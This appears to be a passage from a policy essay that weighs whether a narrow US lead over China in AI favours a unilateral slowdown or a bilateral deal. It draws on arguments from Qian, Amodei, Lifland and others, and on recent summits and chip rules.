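Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, accepts that China is behind and asks when the United States would feel safe. In her reply to Amodei, published in December, Qian argues that nobody has named a sufficient lead, and that US policy implies the answer is always "larger". In her view, impressions of China's other strengths drive the fear more than measured lags do. She examines several of them:

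| Impression | Qian's reply |
|---|---|
| China has a huge supply of scientists, and some are returning from the United States | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025 |
| China generates about twice as much electricity | Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and advanced chips and memory are in shorter supply than power |
| China has more data | Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, and progress increasingly depends on specialised training data |

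Qian concludes that none of these would matter much during a slowdown. Power stations cannot make up for missing chips, and even a real brain drain would take too long to change who leads.

There is more evidence of adoption. Over 30 days in September and October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, according to China Daily. OpenRouter is only one service, and Qian considers adoption largely separate from progress at the frontier. But a government worried about national power has reason to care about more than the frontier. Bauschard argues that drones, for example, depend on factories, minerals and engineers as well as on models.

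If that is what officials fear, a longer lead in models would not make them more willing to slow down, because it would not affect China's factories or power stations. This strengthens Qian's case in one respect.

Her claim that there is no number is less convincing. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two implies a lead of 12 to 24 months if China does not cooperate. In May, Anthropic had forecast that tighter controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of the same length by 2028, according to a summary by gu-log (2026). However, the company did not promise to slow down once it had such a lead, and its forecast of what controls can achieve does not set a threshold for relaxing them.

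Qian thinks measured lags matter little, but her evidence about motives consists of conversations in Washington and examples of public argument. A survey experiment would test her claim better. Researchers could tell one group of officials that China is seven months behind, tell another that it is 3% behind, and give a third no figure, then ask all three how much of a slowdown they would support. Similar answers across the groups would support her claim.

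### Would a short lead favour mutual limits?

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a short lead makes a deal with China necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the US lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

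In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He still wants coordination with China on safety alongside export controls, and praises the new channel for reporting incidents. His main new proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build later ones.

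That proposal would cause a delay shorter than the present lead. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are uncertain results from one group's model, but they suggest that the United States could take Amodei's first steps alone.

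Others doubt that safety measures threaten the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the rules safety advocates are asking for would set America back only 1–2% in the race. It notes that most people who want a complete pause want a treaty that binds China too.

In contrast, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The fear that a slowdown would help China makes most sense if the lead is very short or if the first country to build much more powerful AI wins permanently. Otherwise, a delay of a few weeks would use up only a small part of a seven-month lead.

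Much of this disagreement is therefore about how long a slowdown needs to be. The United States can slow down alone for a few weeks, but no measured lead is long enough for a slowdown of several years. A narrower gap strengthens the case for a deal mainly among people who already believe that safety requires a long delay, while those who think any delay is dangerous see it as a reason to go faster.

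### What else changed during the episodes

Elections, trade talks and AI incidents make it hard to tell which reactions the narrow gap caused. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, so later changes in chip policy could reflect the new government rather than the gap. The September summit followed the Hugging Face attack, which gave both sides a reason to discuss accidents regardless of how far apart their models were.

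The November summit is even harder to interpret. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both leaders wanted results they could show at home. The truce might have led to a friendly summit whether China was two or twelve months behind in AI.

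Neither R1 nor K3 prompted a serious attempt at mutual limits, which is evidence against the claim that a narrow gap reliably leads to them. Rivalry does not rule out cooperation either, since the two governments reached some agreement days after the distillation advisory and the new chip rule. A narrower gap could still make governments more or less willing to cooperate, but the effect could be too weak to see in four cases.

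When Artificial Analysis changed its method in October, the published gap widened, though what each side could do had not changed. If published gaps drove the debate, American alarm should have eased. Weeks later, the House Homeland Security Committee still warned that nobody could safely assume Chinese models were six months behind. This adds only slight separate support for Qian's view that reassuring numbers have little effect, because the committee was mainly concerned with hacking, which is measured by other tests.
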